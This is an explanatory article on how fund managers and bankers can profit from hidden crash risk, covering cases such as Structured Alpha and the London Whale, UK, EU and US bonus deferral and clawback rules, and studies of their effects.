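This can happen without hidden tail risk. Suppose a fund gains 20% in its first year and loses 20% in its second, as it might if it were betting on coin tosses. With an incentive fee of 20% and no management fee, $100 grows to $120, the manager takes $4, and the remaining $116 falls to $92.80. The manager keeps the $4 even though the client has lost $7.20, but the client would probably have noticed the risk before long. The study measures how much managers can keep after a reversal, whether or not hidden tail risk caused it.

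But the yearly totals resemble the record of a put seller. The funds made $154 billion in profits from 1995 to 2007, then lost $156 billion in 2008. Over the whole period, they made nothing for their investors and collected about $52 billion in incentive fees. The dollar loss was so large partly because investors had kept adding money. The funds managed less than $7 billion in 1995 and more than $550 billion in 2008.

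### February 2018

Markets were unusually calm in the years before 2018, and selling insurance against market swings had become popular with ordinary investors. One way to do this was to buy XIV, an exchange-traded note from Credit Suisse. Each day it moved in the opposite direction to futures on the VIX, an index of the S&P 500 volatility implied by option prices. XIV began trading in late 2010 and nearly tripled in value in 2017. On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, the VIX more than doubled, and XIV lost about 96% of its value. Credit Suisse then closed it.

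XIV's issuer had warned in the prospectus that the product's long-term expected value was zero. That makes it hard to call the risk hidden, though many buyers may have looked only at the price chart.

The LJM Preservation and Growth Fund was a mutual fund that sold options on S&P 500 futures. It had been open for just over five years when it lost about 80% in two days. In 2021, the SEC sued the fund's managers over losses of more than $1 billion across the funds they ran. It alleged that they had misled investors about their stress tests. It also alleged that in late 2017, when option premiums were low, they had taken more risk to reach their return targets while telling investors the risk was unchanged.

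If the SEC was right, the calm market made the fund riskier, because when insurance is cheap, a seller has to sell more of it to earn the same income.

### Structured Alpha in March 2020

Allianz Global Investors US, part of the German insurer Allianz, ran a group of funds called Structured Alpha, which bought and sold options on share indexes. About 114 institutions, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, had invested roughly $11 billion. The managers told clients that the funds held hedges against a crash. According to the SEC's 2022 complaint, they had replaced the promised hedges with cheaper ones that would pay out only after a much larger fall in the market. When shares collapsed in March 2020, the funds lost billions of dollars.

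The managers had also altered the reports that would have revealed the danger. In one report, the estimated loss in a market crash was 42.15%. They deleted the 2 and sent investors a figure of 4.15%. In another, they changed a daily loss of 18.26% to 9.26%.

Investors had paid more than $550 million in fees. Allianz's US business pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and three former portfolio managers also pleaded guilty. The group paid investors more than $5 billion in compensation. The investors were fortunate that a large insurer owned the business, because a small independent manager could not have paid that much. They also had evidence of fraud, whereas clients of a manager who takes the same risk and reports it accurately have a much weaker claim.

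### August 2024

More recently, a loss hit Dynamic Alpha, a fund that had been open about its main weakness. Institutional Investor reported that the $700 million fund, run by Lattice Capital in Seattle, traded only S&P 500 options and had made about 16% a year since May 2016. After five years it qualified for an annual survey of hedge funds, where it ranked 21st in 2022, 15th in 2023 and 14th in 2024.

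The fund's managers had always said it would be in trouble if short-term volatility soared without a major fall in shares. In early August 2024, a small rise in Japanese interest rates led investors to unwind trades financed with borrowed yen. The S&P 500 lost 6% over several days, and its volatility during the day rose above 65. Before the market opened on 5 August, the gap between buying and selling prices for its options, normally about $1, reached $180. The managers decided to close the fund when it was down more than 20%. By the time they had sold everything, it had lost 40% in August.

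A source familiar with the fund told Institutional Investor that it would probably have made money that month if the managers had kept their positions, since the market recovered a few days later. The managers couldn't have known the market would recover, and waiting might have cost their clients the rest of their money.

At 16% a year, $100 invested at the start would have grown to about $340 by the end of July 2024 and fallen to $204 after the loss, still about twice the original investment. But anyone who had invested less than about three and a half years before the loss would have ended up with less than they put in, including every investor who first heard of the fund from its ranking in the survey.

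The managers owned a significant part of the fund, so they shared in the loss. They let investors withdraw whatever was left, then opened a new fund with less borrowing and a lower target return. Most investors moved to it. The new fund kept the old high-water mark, so it would have to gain 67% before those investors owed another performance fee. At 8% a year, that would take more than six and a half years. Most investors who leave a failed hedge fund lose this protection.

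### Selling crash insurance openly

Reinsurers take on hurricane and earthquake risk from other insurers, and their shareholders know that a bad year may wipe out the profits of several good ones. The premiums can be fair pay for bearing that risk, and shareholders don't treat them as evidence of skill at predicting disasters.

In the published version of the put-selling study, Jurek and Stafford (2015) found that hedge fund returns from 1996 to 2012 were not reliably distinguishable from those of mechanical put-selling, although standard models gave the funds an alpha of 6% to 10% a year before fees. They showed that returns this high could be fair compensation for crash risk in a market where a small group of investors specialises in bearing it.

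A simple example shows why the fair price can be so high. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a crash that halves an investor's wealth. With a risk aversion of 3, a dollar lost in the crash hurts her 2³ = 8 times as much as a dollar lost in a normal year. If a fund will lose half its value in the same crash, the return *r* above the risk-free rate that she needs in normal years to make a small investment worthwhile is

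0.98 × *r* = 0.02 × 8 × 50%, so *r* ≈ 8.2%

The investor's average excess return, including the crashes, is about 7% a year. The fund's manager needs no skill to produce it, and the investor hasn't been cheated. The more of her money she puts into the fund, the higher the return she should ask for, because a crash would hurt her more.

The premium becomes fake alpha when the manager charges for it as skill. A client can check for this by comparing the fund with a put-selling portfolio that would lose as much in the same crash. Suppose the fund earns 12% a year before fees and would lose 40% if shares fell by a quarter, while the matching put-selling portfolio earns 10%. At most two percentage points of the fund's return are alpha. A fee of 2% of assets plus 20% of profits takes 4.4 points and leaves the client with 7.6%, less than the 10% she could have earned by selling the puts herself.

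The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the loss. If the manager reported a loss of 4% instead of 40%, the matching put-selling portfolio would be a tenth as large and earn about a tenth of the premium. Nearly all of the fund's return would then look like skill. That is why the deleted digit at Structured Alpha mattered so much, even though the clients knew the funds traded options.

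## How are deferred pay and clawbacks meant to work, and what do the rules require now?

Managers profit from hidden tail risk because the loss is rare, the evaluation window is short, and they can keep what they collected before the loss. The pay rules that regulators wrote after 2008 address the last two conditions. In many countries banks must now hold back part of a senior employee's bonus for years, and in some they must also try to recover bonuses already paid.

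### Ways to keep hold of a bonus

Deferral means paying part of a bonus years after the performance that earned it. This lengthens the evaluation window, because the bank can see how a trade turns out before it pays the full bonus. But if the deferred sum is fixed, the trader will receive it however the trade turns out, unless the bank itself fails.

Banks therefore combine deferral with malus, which means cutting a deferred bonus before paying it. Clawback means recovering a bonus after paying it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, points out in *Remuneration* (2025) that the two terms are easy to confuse. Both stop people from keeping rewards they earned before a loss. Malus is much easier to carry out because the bank still has the money, whereas clawback means getting it back from someone who may have spent it, paid tax on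 it or left the country.

A bank can also pay part of the bonus in its own shares and make the employee hold them for a time. If the bank then suffers a large loss, the shares fall and the employee loses money without anyone having to prove fault. This works better for chief executives than for traders. If a trader holds £500,000 of shares in a bank worth £50 billion and loses the bank £500 million, the bank's value falls by about 1% and the trader's shares lose about £5,000. With malus, the bank could cancel the trader's whole deferred bonus.

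Banks can also pay part of the bonus in their own bonds, in line with Rajan's 2005 suggestion, so that the employee shares losses with the bank's lenders as well as its shareholders.

As Foster and Young showed, even a perfect clawback would not keep out everyone who fakes skill.

### The 2009 standards

Most of today's rules go back to standards published in September 2009 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB 2009), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators. The FSB wanted large financial firms to defer 40% to 60% of the bonuses of senior executives and others who could put the firm at risk, and more than 60% for the highest paid. Firms were to defer this pay for at least three years, award more than half of the bonus in shares or something similar, and cut unpaid cash bonuses if the firm or the employee's line of business lost money.

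The standards also called for firms to make employees promise not to hedge their own pay, for example by betting against the bank's shares in a private account.

A rare loss may not occur within three years. The 1%/99% strategy has a 70% chance of avoiding one for that long. The FSB said that the period should suit the business and its risks, but a firm can't easily choose a period to suit a risk it doesn't know about.

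### What the UK changed in October 2025

The UK used to be much stricter than this, making its highest-paid senior managers wait seven years for the last part of a bonus. In October 2025 the regulators cut the wait to four years, the same as for other "material risk takers" (employees whose work can seriously affect a bank's risk). The table compares the old and new minimum rules for the highest-paid senior managers, using the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) and the current PRA Rulebook.

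| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral period | 7 years | 4 years |
| First deferred payment | After 3 years | After 1 year |
| Further wait before selling deferred shares | 6–12 months | None |
| Deferred part of a £1 million bonus | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Clawback period | 7 years, or 10 during an investigation | 7 years, or 10 during an investigation |

The new deferred amount is lower because the higher rate now applies only to the part of the bonus above £660,000:

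0.40 × £660,000 + 0.60 × £340,000 = £468,000

At least half of the bonus must still be in shares or other instruments. Employees are exempt from deferral if they earn no more than £660,000 in total and no more than a third of that is bonus.

If a bank pays the deferred part of a bonus in equal yearly instalments as early as the rules allow, the average delay is now two and a half years, down from five. That is proportionally a larger cut than the drop from seven years to four. Banks could also apply the new timetable to bonuses they had already awarded but not yet paid.

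The regulators had first proposed a five-year deferral period for senior managers, but shortened it after banks responded. They wanted to bring the UK's rules closer to those of other countries and help its banks compete for staff. They also hoped banks would move pay from salaries into bonuses, which a bank can reduce more quickly when someone makes a bad decision or profits fall, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025).

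Their main evidence that four years is long enough was an internal PRA analysis of how long bad outcomes take to emerge. About 70% of recent bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision that led to them, but fewer than half did within three, so the PRA turned down a request for a three-year minimum.

There are two reasons to doubt that a four-year rule would catch 70% of bad outcomes. One is that banks pay the deferred amount in stages, and may have paid three-quarters of it after three years. The PRA's figures imply that if someone made a bad decision shortly before receiving a bonus, in more than half of cases the bank would have at most a quarter of the deferred part left to cut when it found out.

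The other is that the analysis could only include outcomes that somebody had discovered. A 2022 decision that causes a loss in 2030 would not be in the data. Unless the PRA adjusted for this, its figures understate how long problems take to emerge, and the bias is worst for rare losses. If a trader keeps running the 1%/99% strategy, there is only a 38% chance that the loss will come within four years, and a 57% chance within seven.

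The PRA accepted that more problems would emerge after the deferral period, and it relied partly on other rules to deal with them. For instance, banks should stop all deferred payments to anyone under investigation, and they can cut a person's unpaid bonuses from one year for a failure in another.

### If the loss comes in year two, four or six

Suppose a senior manager at a UK bank runs the 1%/99% strategy and receives a £1 million bonus at the end of every clean year. The loss comes at the start of year two, four or six. The table shows how much of the bonuses the bank would not yet have paid in each case, assuming it defers the minimum and pays each instalment as early as the rules allow.

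| Start of | First bonus, 4-year rule | First bonus, 7-year rule | All bonuses, 4-year rule | All bonuses, 7-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | £468,000 | £600,000 | £0.47m of £1m | £0.60m of £1m |
| Year 4 | £234,000 | £600,000 | £1.05m of £3m | £1.80m of £3m |
| Year 6 | £0 | £360,000 | £1.17m of £5m | £2.64m of £5m |

By the start of year six, the bank could cut 23% of the manager's bonuses under the new four-year rule, compared with 53% under the old one. The unpaid amount also stops growing under the new rule, so after ten clean years the manager would have received £8.83 million in bonuses and have only £1.17 million still at stake. The difference is smaller for ordinary traders, because most already had shorter deferral periods before the reform.

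In principle, clawback could recover the rest of the five bonuses, because it applies for seven years from each award. For senior managers, this period can be extended to ten years if the bank or a regulator starts an investigation in time. The regulators set these periods in 2015 (CMS Law-Now, 2015) and left them unchanged in the 2025 reform.

But a bank needs stronger grounds to recover a bonus than to withhold one. Under the PRA Rulebook, it should cut unpaid bonuses if

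- there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or a material error,
- the bank or the employee's business unit suffers a material downturn in its financial performance, or
- either suffers a material failure of risk management.

A bank must make "all reasonable efforts" to recover bonuses it has already paid in the first and third cases only. Its clawback policy must also cover people responsible for conduct that caused significant losses, but a downturn alone does not require the bank to recover bonuses.

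This distinction matters when the 1%/99% strategy finally fails. The business unit has plainly had a downturn, so the bank can cut the unpaid £1.17 million. To recover the £3.83 million it has already paid, it would have to show that something besides the loss went wrong. The manager could reply that every trade was within the limits and that a 1% event is bound to happen sometimes. After losses like those at UBS, a bank could probably point to a failure of risk management, but it would then have to consider how close each employee was to the failure and how responsible they were for it.

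Changing jobs weakens the rules further. A new employer often compensates a recruit for unpaid bonuses at the old one. If the old bank later decides that it would have cut those bonuses, the new employer must reduce the replacement or try to recover it. But this applies only to misbehaviour, material errors and failures of risk management, so someone who leaves before the loss does not lose the replacement because of a downturn at the old bank.

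### The European Union and the United States

EU law requires banks to defer at least 40% of large bonuses for at least four years, or five for the top management of significant banks. Before the reform, the PRA Rulebook set the same minimum for some UK managers. The UK's minimum deferral period for its most senior bankers was longer than the EU's and is now shorter. The EU also caps bonuses at 100% of salary, or 200% with shareholder approval. The UK abolished its version of this cap in 2023.

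The United States has two sets of provisions, both from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. One covers companies in every industry whose shares trade on US exchanges. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, if such a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must recover any executive bonuses that it would not have paid on the correct figures. The rule goes back three financial years. Executives must repay even if they had nothing to do with the error. National Law Review noted this contrast with British clawback when both sets of rules were still proposals.

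This rule does almost nothing about hidden tail risk, because the accounts for the good years are usually correct and there is nothing to restate. It also covers only executives, not traders.

The other provision, section 956, addresses the right problem. It tells six federal agencies to prohibit financial firms from paying bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a material loss, according to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016). Congress set a deadline of April 2011 for the rules. The agencies published a joint proposal that year and another in 2016, but finalized neither. The 2016 proposal would have required senior executives at the largest banks to defer 60% of their yearly incentive pay for four years.

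Some of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again in May 2024, for institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, said the proposal would not go ahead without all six agencies. When a member of Congress pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, to help finish the rule, Powell replied that he would first like to understand what problem it would solve, according to Troutman (2024).

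In *Bank Regulation* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged all six agencies to finish the rule. In December 2025 the SEC answered that it could not act alone and that no further action was required. In February and March 2026 the other five either had nothing to report or said they were still willing to work on a rule. Fifteen years after the deadline, the US still had no binding rule on deferral at banks. Banks have their own clawback policies, and regulators have guidelines and can raise concerns during inspections.

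### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan, the largest US bank, used its own clawback policy in 2012. Its chief investment office invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out. A team in London also traded credit derivatives, which pay out when companies default. The bank had set up the derivatives portfolio to protect against a credit crisis, and the portfolio made about $400 million in late 2011 when American Airlines went bankrupt.

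In early 2012 the traders sold large amounts of default insurance on financially strong companies, partly to pay for insurance on weaker ones. The net size of the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. Other traders noticed the size of the trades and nicknamed Bruno Iksil, the trader behind them, the London Whale.

In January the position pushed the chief investment office over its own value-at-risk (VaR) limit and helped push the whole bank over its limit too. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model that it had been developing, which cut its measured risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, so the traders could keep trading.

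Staff ran the new model through a series of spreadsheets and copied figures between them by hand. One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. JPMorgan's internal investigation concluded that this probably halved the volatility in the calculation.

In May, JPMorgan announced a loss of about $2 billion and went back to the old model, which roughly doubled the office's first-quarter VaR. The loss eventually reached at least $6.2 billion. The old model would not have predicted a loss that large either, since it estimated losses over a single day in fairly ordinary markets. But it would have kept the office over its limit, so someone would have had to cut the position or openly approve a higher limit.

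JPMorgan dismissed three people in London and took back about two years' pay from each by cancelling shares they had not yet received and recovering some that they had. Ina Drew, the head of the office, resigned and gave up a similar amount. The bank put the total at more than $100 million. Its board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's yearly pay to $11.5 million.

This was an unusually favourable case for recovery. The loss came within months of the trades, so the bank still held much of the pay. It also knew who had made the decisions, and it had the money to pursue them and a motive to do so because it had been publicly embarrassed. Even so, the recovered pay covered less than 2% of the loss. Clawback can't fully compensate a bank for its losses, so its value depends on whether the threat makes people more careful beforehand.

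### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's problem developed more slowly. In 2020 and 2021 its deposits from technology companies grew quickly, and it invested much of the money in long-term bonds. These paid a little more than short-term bonds but would lose value if interest rates rose. Rates rose sharply in 2022. By the end of the year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, a loss nearly as large as its capital. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its profits.

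Like JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank changed a model when the results were unwelcome. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure found that in 2022 it assumed its deposits would stay for longer, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The bank paid yearly bonuses on 10 March, and regulators closed it later that day.

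Silicon Valley Bank was one of three large US banks to fail that spring. The GAO found that their top executives had received about $130 million in shares since January 2021 and had sold or otherwise disposed of about $214 million worth. The GAO also compared the three banks with eight similar ones and found little difference in pay. Incentive pay made up 86% of the typical package at the failed banks and 83% at the others, and every package in both groups included risk-limiting features that matched the federal guidelines.

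In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank for mismanagement. Such a lawsuit is a slow substitute for malus, because the FDIC has to prove in court that individuals were at fault, whereas a bank that hasn't yet paid bonuses can cut them and leave the employees to sue.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse employees sued over cancelled bonuses. The Swiss bank had lost its customers' confidence after years of scandals and losses, and in March 2023 the government arranged its sale to UBS with state financial support. That May, the finance ministry ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all unpaid bonuses for its executive board, half of those one level down and a quarter of those two levels down. The order affected about 1,000 people.

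Twelve of them won their case in March 2025. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023* says that the bonuses were binding claims under their employment contracts and that a permanent ban on paying them was unlawful. The court thought the law allowed the government only to postpone the payments. It also found no proof that the individuals were to blame for the bank's collapse, according to Blick's *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen*.

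Switzerland's highest court overturned the judgment on 16 September 2026, and its ruling is final. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at Swiss Top Court* reported that the judges held that the law allows the government to cancel bonuses when a bank receives state aid. Merely postponing the bonuses would let the bankers benefit from the aid later and create "perverse incentives". The cuts were meant to prevent such conduct, not to punish it, so the government didn't have to show that each person was at fault. The employees' pay plans had also included a warning that they might lose their bonuses.

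The cancelled bonuses were small. cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* gives the average cut as 68,000 francs, compared with about 1.4 million francs in cash that each person kept from their last year. If that average applies to all 1,000 people, the government cancelled about 68 million francs. Blick reported that Credit Suisse had paid 32 billion francs in bonuses over its last ten years, in which it lost 3.2 billion overall. The order covered only unpaid bonuses, and settling even those took more than three years of litigation.

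Some Credit Suisse bankers lost more because the bank had paid them in a form of debt. Their "contingent capital awards" were tied to its AT1 bonds, a risky type of bond that a bank can write off in a crisis. During the rescue, the Swiss financial regulator ordered the bank to write off all of these bonds, which made the awards worthless. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received about 3 billion francs, so bankers who held Credit Suisse shares kept a small part of the shares' value.

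Two former managers in the US challenged the loss of their awards. An arbitration panel rejected their claim and a New York court has upheld that decision, according to cash.ch's *UBS gewinnt US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager*, though other bankers' lawsuits continue. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2025 that the bond write-off was unlawful (Bahar, 2025, *AT1*), and UBS is appealing. If UBS loses, the bankers may try to have their awards restored along with the bonds.

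## Do deferred pay and clawbacks reduce hidden risk?

The Swiss government cancelled Credit Suisse's bonuses after the bank had collapsed. Deferral is supposed to work earlier, by making people careful while they still have money at stake. But a deferral rule controls only one part of a contract, and the bank still decides how large the bonus is, what it depends on and how much salary goes with it. A bank that wanted its staff to take risks before the rule will probably still want that afterwards.

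### Waiting to learn, and paying for the wait

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, modelled how a bank would respond to such requirements. In their model, a manager decides once, in private, how much care to put into managing risk. More care lowers the chance of the bank failing at any later date. A careful bank and a careless one earn the same profits until they fail, so the only evidence of care is that the bank is still in business. One case they had in mind was a manager who imitates alpha by selling out-of-the-money puts.

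Shareholders set the manager's pay. They want less care from the manager than society wants, because lenders expect a government rescue and so charge low interest however risky the bank is. Without regulation, the cheapest contract pays a single bonus on a set date if the bank has survived until then.

A later date makes the bonus a better test of care. But the manager is more impatient than the shareholders, so a distant bonus costs them more than it is worth to her. To motivate a level of care *a* with a bonus in year *T*, they pay

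cost = [*c*′(*a*) ÷ *I*(*T*)] × e^(Δ*r* × *T*)

Here *c*′(*a*) is the extra effort the manager needs to take a little more care, and Δ*r* is the gap between her discount rate and the shareholders'. *I*(*T*) measures how strongly survival to year *T* depends on her care.

If the risk of failure is constant over time, *I*(*T*) grows in proportion to *T*, and the cost is lowest when *T* = 1 ÷ Δ*r*. For a very impatient manager, with a Δ*r* of 25% a year, the lowest-cost *T* is four years.

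| Bonus paid after | Cost of motivating the same care (four years = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 189 |
| 2 years | 121 |
| 4 years | 100 |
| 7 years | 121 |
| 10 years | 179 |

A rule that made this bank wait seven years would raise the cost of motivating any amount of care by 21%, so shareholders would pay for less of it. The manager would then be less careful, even though her bonus had become a better test of her care. But if Δ*r* were 5%, the bank would choose to wait 20 years anyway, so the rule would change nothing.

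### When a required minimum helps

The example assumes that the manager earns more than she could elsewhere. If competition from other employers determines the value of her pay, the bank has to motivate extra care by making her wait longer for the bonus rather than by offering a more valuable package.

Suppose such a bank would choose a three-year wait, and the regulator requires slightly more. This raises the cost of contracts that motivate less care, but not of those that motivate a lot of care, because they already involve a longer wait. Shareholders then switch to a contract that motivates more care. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a moderate minimum wait reliably increases care in this case.

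When the manager does earn more than she could elsewhere, a moderate minimum deferral period can make her more or less careful. In one family of examples, it increases care if later years of survival reveal more about her care than earlier ones, and reduces it if they reveal less. Between these cases is a constant risk, like that of the 1%/99% strategy, where a slightly longer wait has no effect.

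A long enough minimum deferral period reduces the manager's care in every case. More care requires bigger bonuses, which cost more to defer, so care falls towards zero as the required wait grows. Where competition fixes the value of the manager's pay, shareholders also move some of it into salary, which the rule doesn't cover.

Adding a clawback on bonuses makes no difference in the model, because a bank that must wait until year four to pay a bonus already finds it worthwhile to cancel the bonus if the bank fails before then. A clawback helps only if it also covers salary and if competition for the manager is strong enough. The bank then can't get around the clawback by paying her more in salary.

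A clawback can also fail if the bonus rises more than proportionally with returns. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023), a review by Bank of England staff, describes a model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka in which banks use such bonuses to restore excessive risk-taking. Suppose a safe trade earns 10, while a risky one has a 40% chance of earning 20 and otherwise fails. With a bonus of a tenth of the return and a perfect clawback, the safe trade pays the trader 1 and the risky one pays 0.8 on average. If doubling the return instead quadruples the bonus, the risky trade pays 1.6 on average.

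Hoffmann and colleagues described pay rules as treating a symptom. Capital requirements address the cause, because shareholders who have to fund more of the bank themselves have less reason to want the risk. The less capital a regulator requires, the longer the deferral period it needs, and if required capital is low enough, deferral alone can't make up the difference.

This theory fits banks whose owners knowingly want more risk than society does. It fits UBS less well, because its directors wanted little risk and didn't know how much the bank had taken. Directors who can't see a risk aren't paying anyone to avoid it, so requiring deferred pay might add some care where there was none. The regulator would still have to know how long evidence about a decision takes to emerge, and the UK's estimate left out problems that hadn't yet been discovered.

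### What delay did to loan officers in India

Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, measured the downside of delaying pay with 206 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers judged small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed. Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid on time, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the lender had rejected.

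Under the basic scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining an application. A stronger scheme rewarded good loans more and fined officers for bad ones. It raised the lender's profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan, or about 3% of the typical loan.

In some sessions, Cole and colleagues measured effort by charging officers 3 rupees for each extra section of a loan file. Officers bought about four sections per loan on average. Compared with officers paid immediately under the basic scheme, those on the stronger scheme bought about 1.2 more sections per loan when paid immediately, but 0.5 fewer when they had to wait 90 days. The wait therefore cancelled the extra effort that the stronger scheme had produced. The article's headline figure for the fall in effort is smaller, at 5% to 14%.

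The researchers already knew which loans had defaulted, so waiting 90 days gave them no new information. The experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of delay without its main benefit. A real lender would learn something by waiting, mostly in the first five months, when more than 90% of defaults on these loans occurred, but useful evidence about tail risk may take decades to appear.

Delaying the bonus also had one good effect. It made loans more profitable under a third scheme, which paid officers for every loan they approved, whether or not the borrower repaid.

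In another treatment, which resembled a clawback, officers began with 200 rupees that they could lose by approving bad loans. They seemed to check files slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The volume bonus also affected how officers saw risk. They rated the same applications as safer when they earned a bonus for every approval, although the ratings didn't affect their pay. A bank that relied on those ratings might have underestimated the risk of its loans. Still, one in six of these applications came from a known defaulter, so the experiment concerns effort and ordinary credit risk and provides little evidence about rare disasters.

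### Malus and bonus caps in the laboratory

Bank of England staff tested bonus rules on volunteers who chose investments for an imaginary bank. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices*, first asked the volunteers to invest an imaginary inheritance, to see how much risk they would take with their own money. They then randomly assigned each person to one of three bonus schemes: a share of any positive return, the same share up to a cap, or the same share with malus, which cancelled the bonus if the investment failed in the next period of the game.

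People on the uncapped scheme took more risk than they had with the inheritance. Those with a cap or malus chose high-risk assets less often. But when the experimenters paid a bonus only for reaching a high target, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Even with malus, someone who will get no bonus for a modest return has little to lose by taking more risk.

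The cap also seemed to reduce effort. Participants could discover more investments by doing arithmetic, but nearly 20% of the capped group didn't attempt any calculations, compared with 9% of the uncapped group and 7% of the malus group. Malus didn't discourage people the way the 90-day wait had in India, perhaps because it involved only one more period of a game.

In a later experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane paid some participants according to how they did against their peers. These participants took more risk, and both the cap and malus were much less effective, which fits Rajan's argument that comparison with rivals pushes managers towards risk. People took less risk when their bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss.

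Both experiments show that malus can change behaviour, but other clauses in the same contract can undo the change. They measured how much risk people chose when small sums were at stake. Neither tested whether someone would hide the risk of a loss that might not come for ten years.

### How banks rearranged pay

Pay records show that banks adjusted in some of the ways the theory predicts. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) studied material risk takers at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. The UK still capped bonuses then, and most of the banks used the higher limit of 200% of fixed pay.

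When someone's bonus exceeded 175% of fixed pay, their fixed pay grew about 5% more over the next year than that of similar colleagues further from the limit, and their total pay didn't grow significantly more slowly. Much of the extra fixed pay came as "role-based allowances", which banks pay in cash and can't later cut or recover as they can a bonus. For these people, a rule meant to reduce risk-taking had moved money into a form that malus and clawback don't cover. However, only about 4% of the sample were this close to the limit.

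In 2016 the UK lengthened the minimum deferral period to five or seven years for some senior staff and left it at three for others. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared the two groups before and after the change. Total pay rose more for the staff whose deferral period was lengthened. Some banks had been deferring a larger share of bonuses than the rules required. This extra share had averaged only about 5% of bonuses, and it nearly halved for the affected staff.

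The UK also made senior bankers more personally accountable in 2016, which could explain part of the rise in pay. However, pay also rose for people who faced longer deferral but not the new accountability rules. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that higher salaries after a deferral rule could be a sign that the regulator had gone too far. Fixed pay grew faster in the affected group, but bonuses didn't shrink relative to fixed pay, so the data only partly match this sign. The data also don't measure risk.

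The industry's complaint that long deferral makes staff more expensive therefore has some support. Glass Lewis' *Uncapping UK Banker Pay* describes the same concern among pay committees at banks, which compete for staff with employers in countries where deferral is shorter. The rule may still be worth the extra cost if it makes a crisis less likely.

Removing a rule doesn't necessarily reduce pay either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) summarises a study of the UK's decision to abolish its bonus cap in October 2023. In 2024, top managers' total pay at UK banks rose by about 17%, or $2.43 million, relative to pay at EU banks, which still had the cap. Bonuses accounted for most of the increase. UK regulators had hoped their 2025 reform would lead banks to replace salary with bonuses, but in the first year without a cap,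 fixed pay stayed the same.

### Staff who leave, and bonuses that follow them

Banks also argue that strict rules drive staff away. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2024) reported criticism that the UK's deferral rules went further than international norms and made large UK banks unattractive places to work. The best evidence concerns the EU cap. A study by Colonnello and co-authors, described in a 2023 review by Harris and colleagues, found that the cap didn't harm European banks' ability to keep their best executives. Turnover among chief executives rose only at banks performing badly, possibly because shareholders were watching them more closely.

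This is only partly reassuring, because executives mostly move between banks that face similar rules. Hoffmann and colleagues thought traders' outside offers were more likely to come from hedge funds, which the rules don't cover. In their model, though, strong outside offers make moderate deferral reliably effective. If hedge funds are poaching a bank's traders, conditions there favour the rule, provided the deferral period isn't too long.

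A trader can also protect her deferred pay from a later loss by moving to a bank that buys it out. Suppose she would lose £1 million of unpaid bonuses by resigning. A rival that wants her must usually offer to replace them, which makes her more expensive to hire and helps her current bank keep her. But suppose she has also sold crash insurance, with a 20% chance that the loss comes before the bonuses are due and her current bank cancels them all. She can then expect £800,000 on average if she stays, but the full £1 million if she moves, unless her old bank later finds misconduct or a failure of risk management.

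The incentive is therefore strongest for people who know that their positions are dangerous. Tying replacement bonuses to the later results of the old positions would remove that incentive, but the new employer would need information from a competitor. None of the studies described here followed bankers' deferred pay from one employer to the next, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Whether banks became safer

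Some studies measure the risk of banks themselves. Kleymenova and Tuna, cited by Sakalauskaite and Harris, compared UK banks with banks in other countries and with non-financial companies after the UK introduced its first pay code in 2010. They found that UK banks became less exposed to systemic risk (the risk of trouble spreading through the whole financial system) and contributed less to it. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, apparently a summary of the same research, adds that firms deferred more of their bonuses, but that deferred pay became less sensitive to performance.

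This is the most encouraging result for deferral, and it concerns systemic risk, which is closer to tail risk than ordinary volatility is. But the code changed several things at once, and banks everywhere were rebuilding after the crisis. A comparison with foreign banks controls only for changes that affected both groups equally.

The evidence on bonus caps is less favourable. Colonnello and co-authors found that EU banks' risk-adjusted performance (returns relative to ordinary risk) worsened after the cap. The study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found no significant rise in UK banks' credit risk, tail risk or idiosyncratic volatility (swings specific to one bank) when the UK removed its cap, but market beta and borrowing did rise significantly. The researchers suggested that managers with larger bonuses prefer market risk because they can hedge it in their own portfolios.

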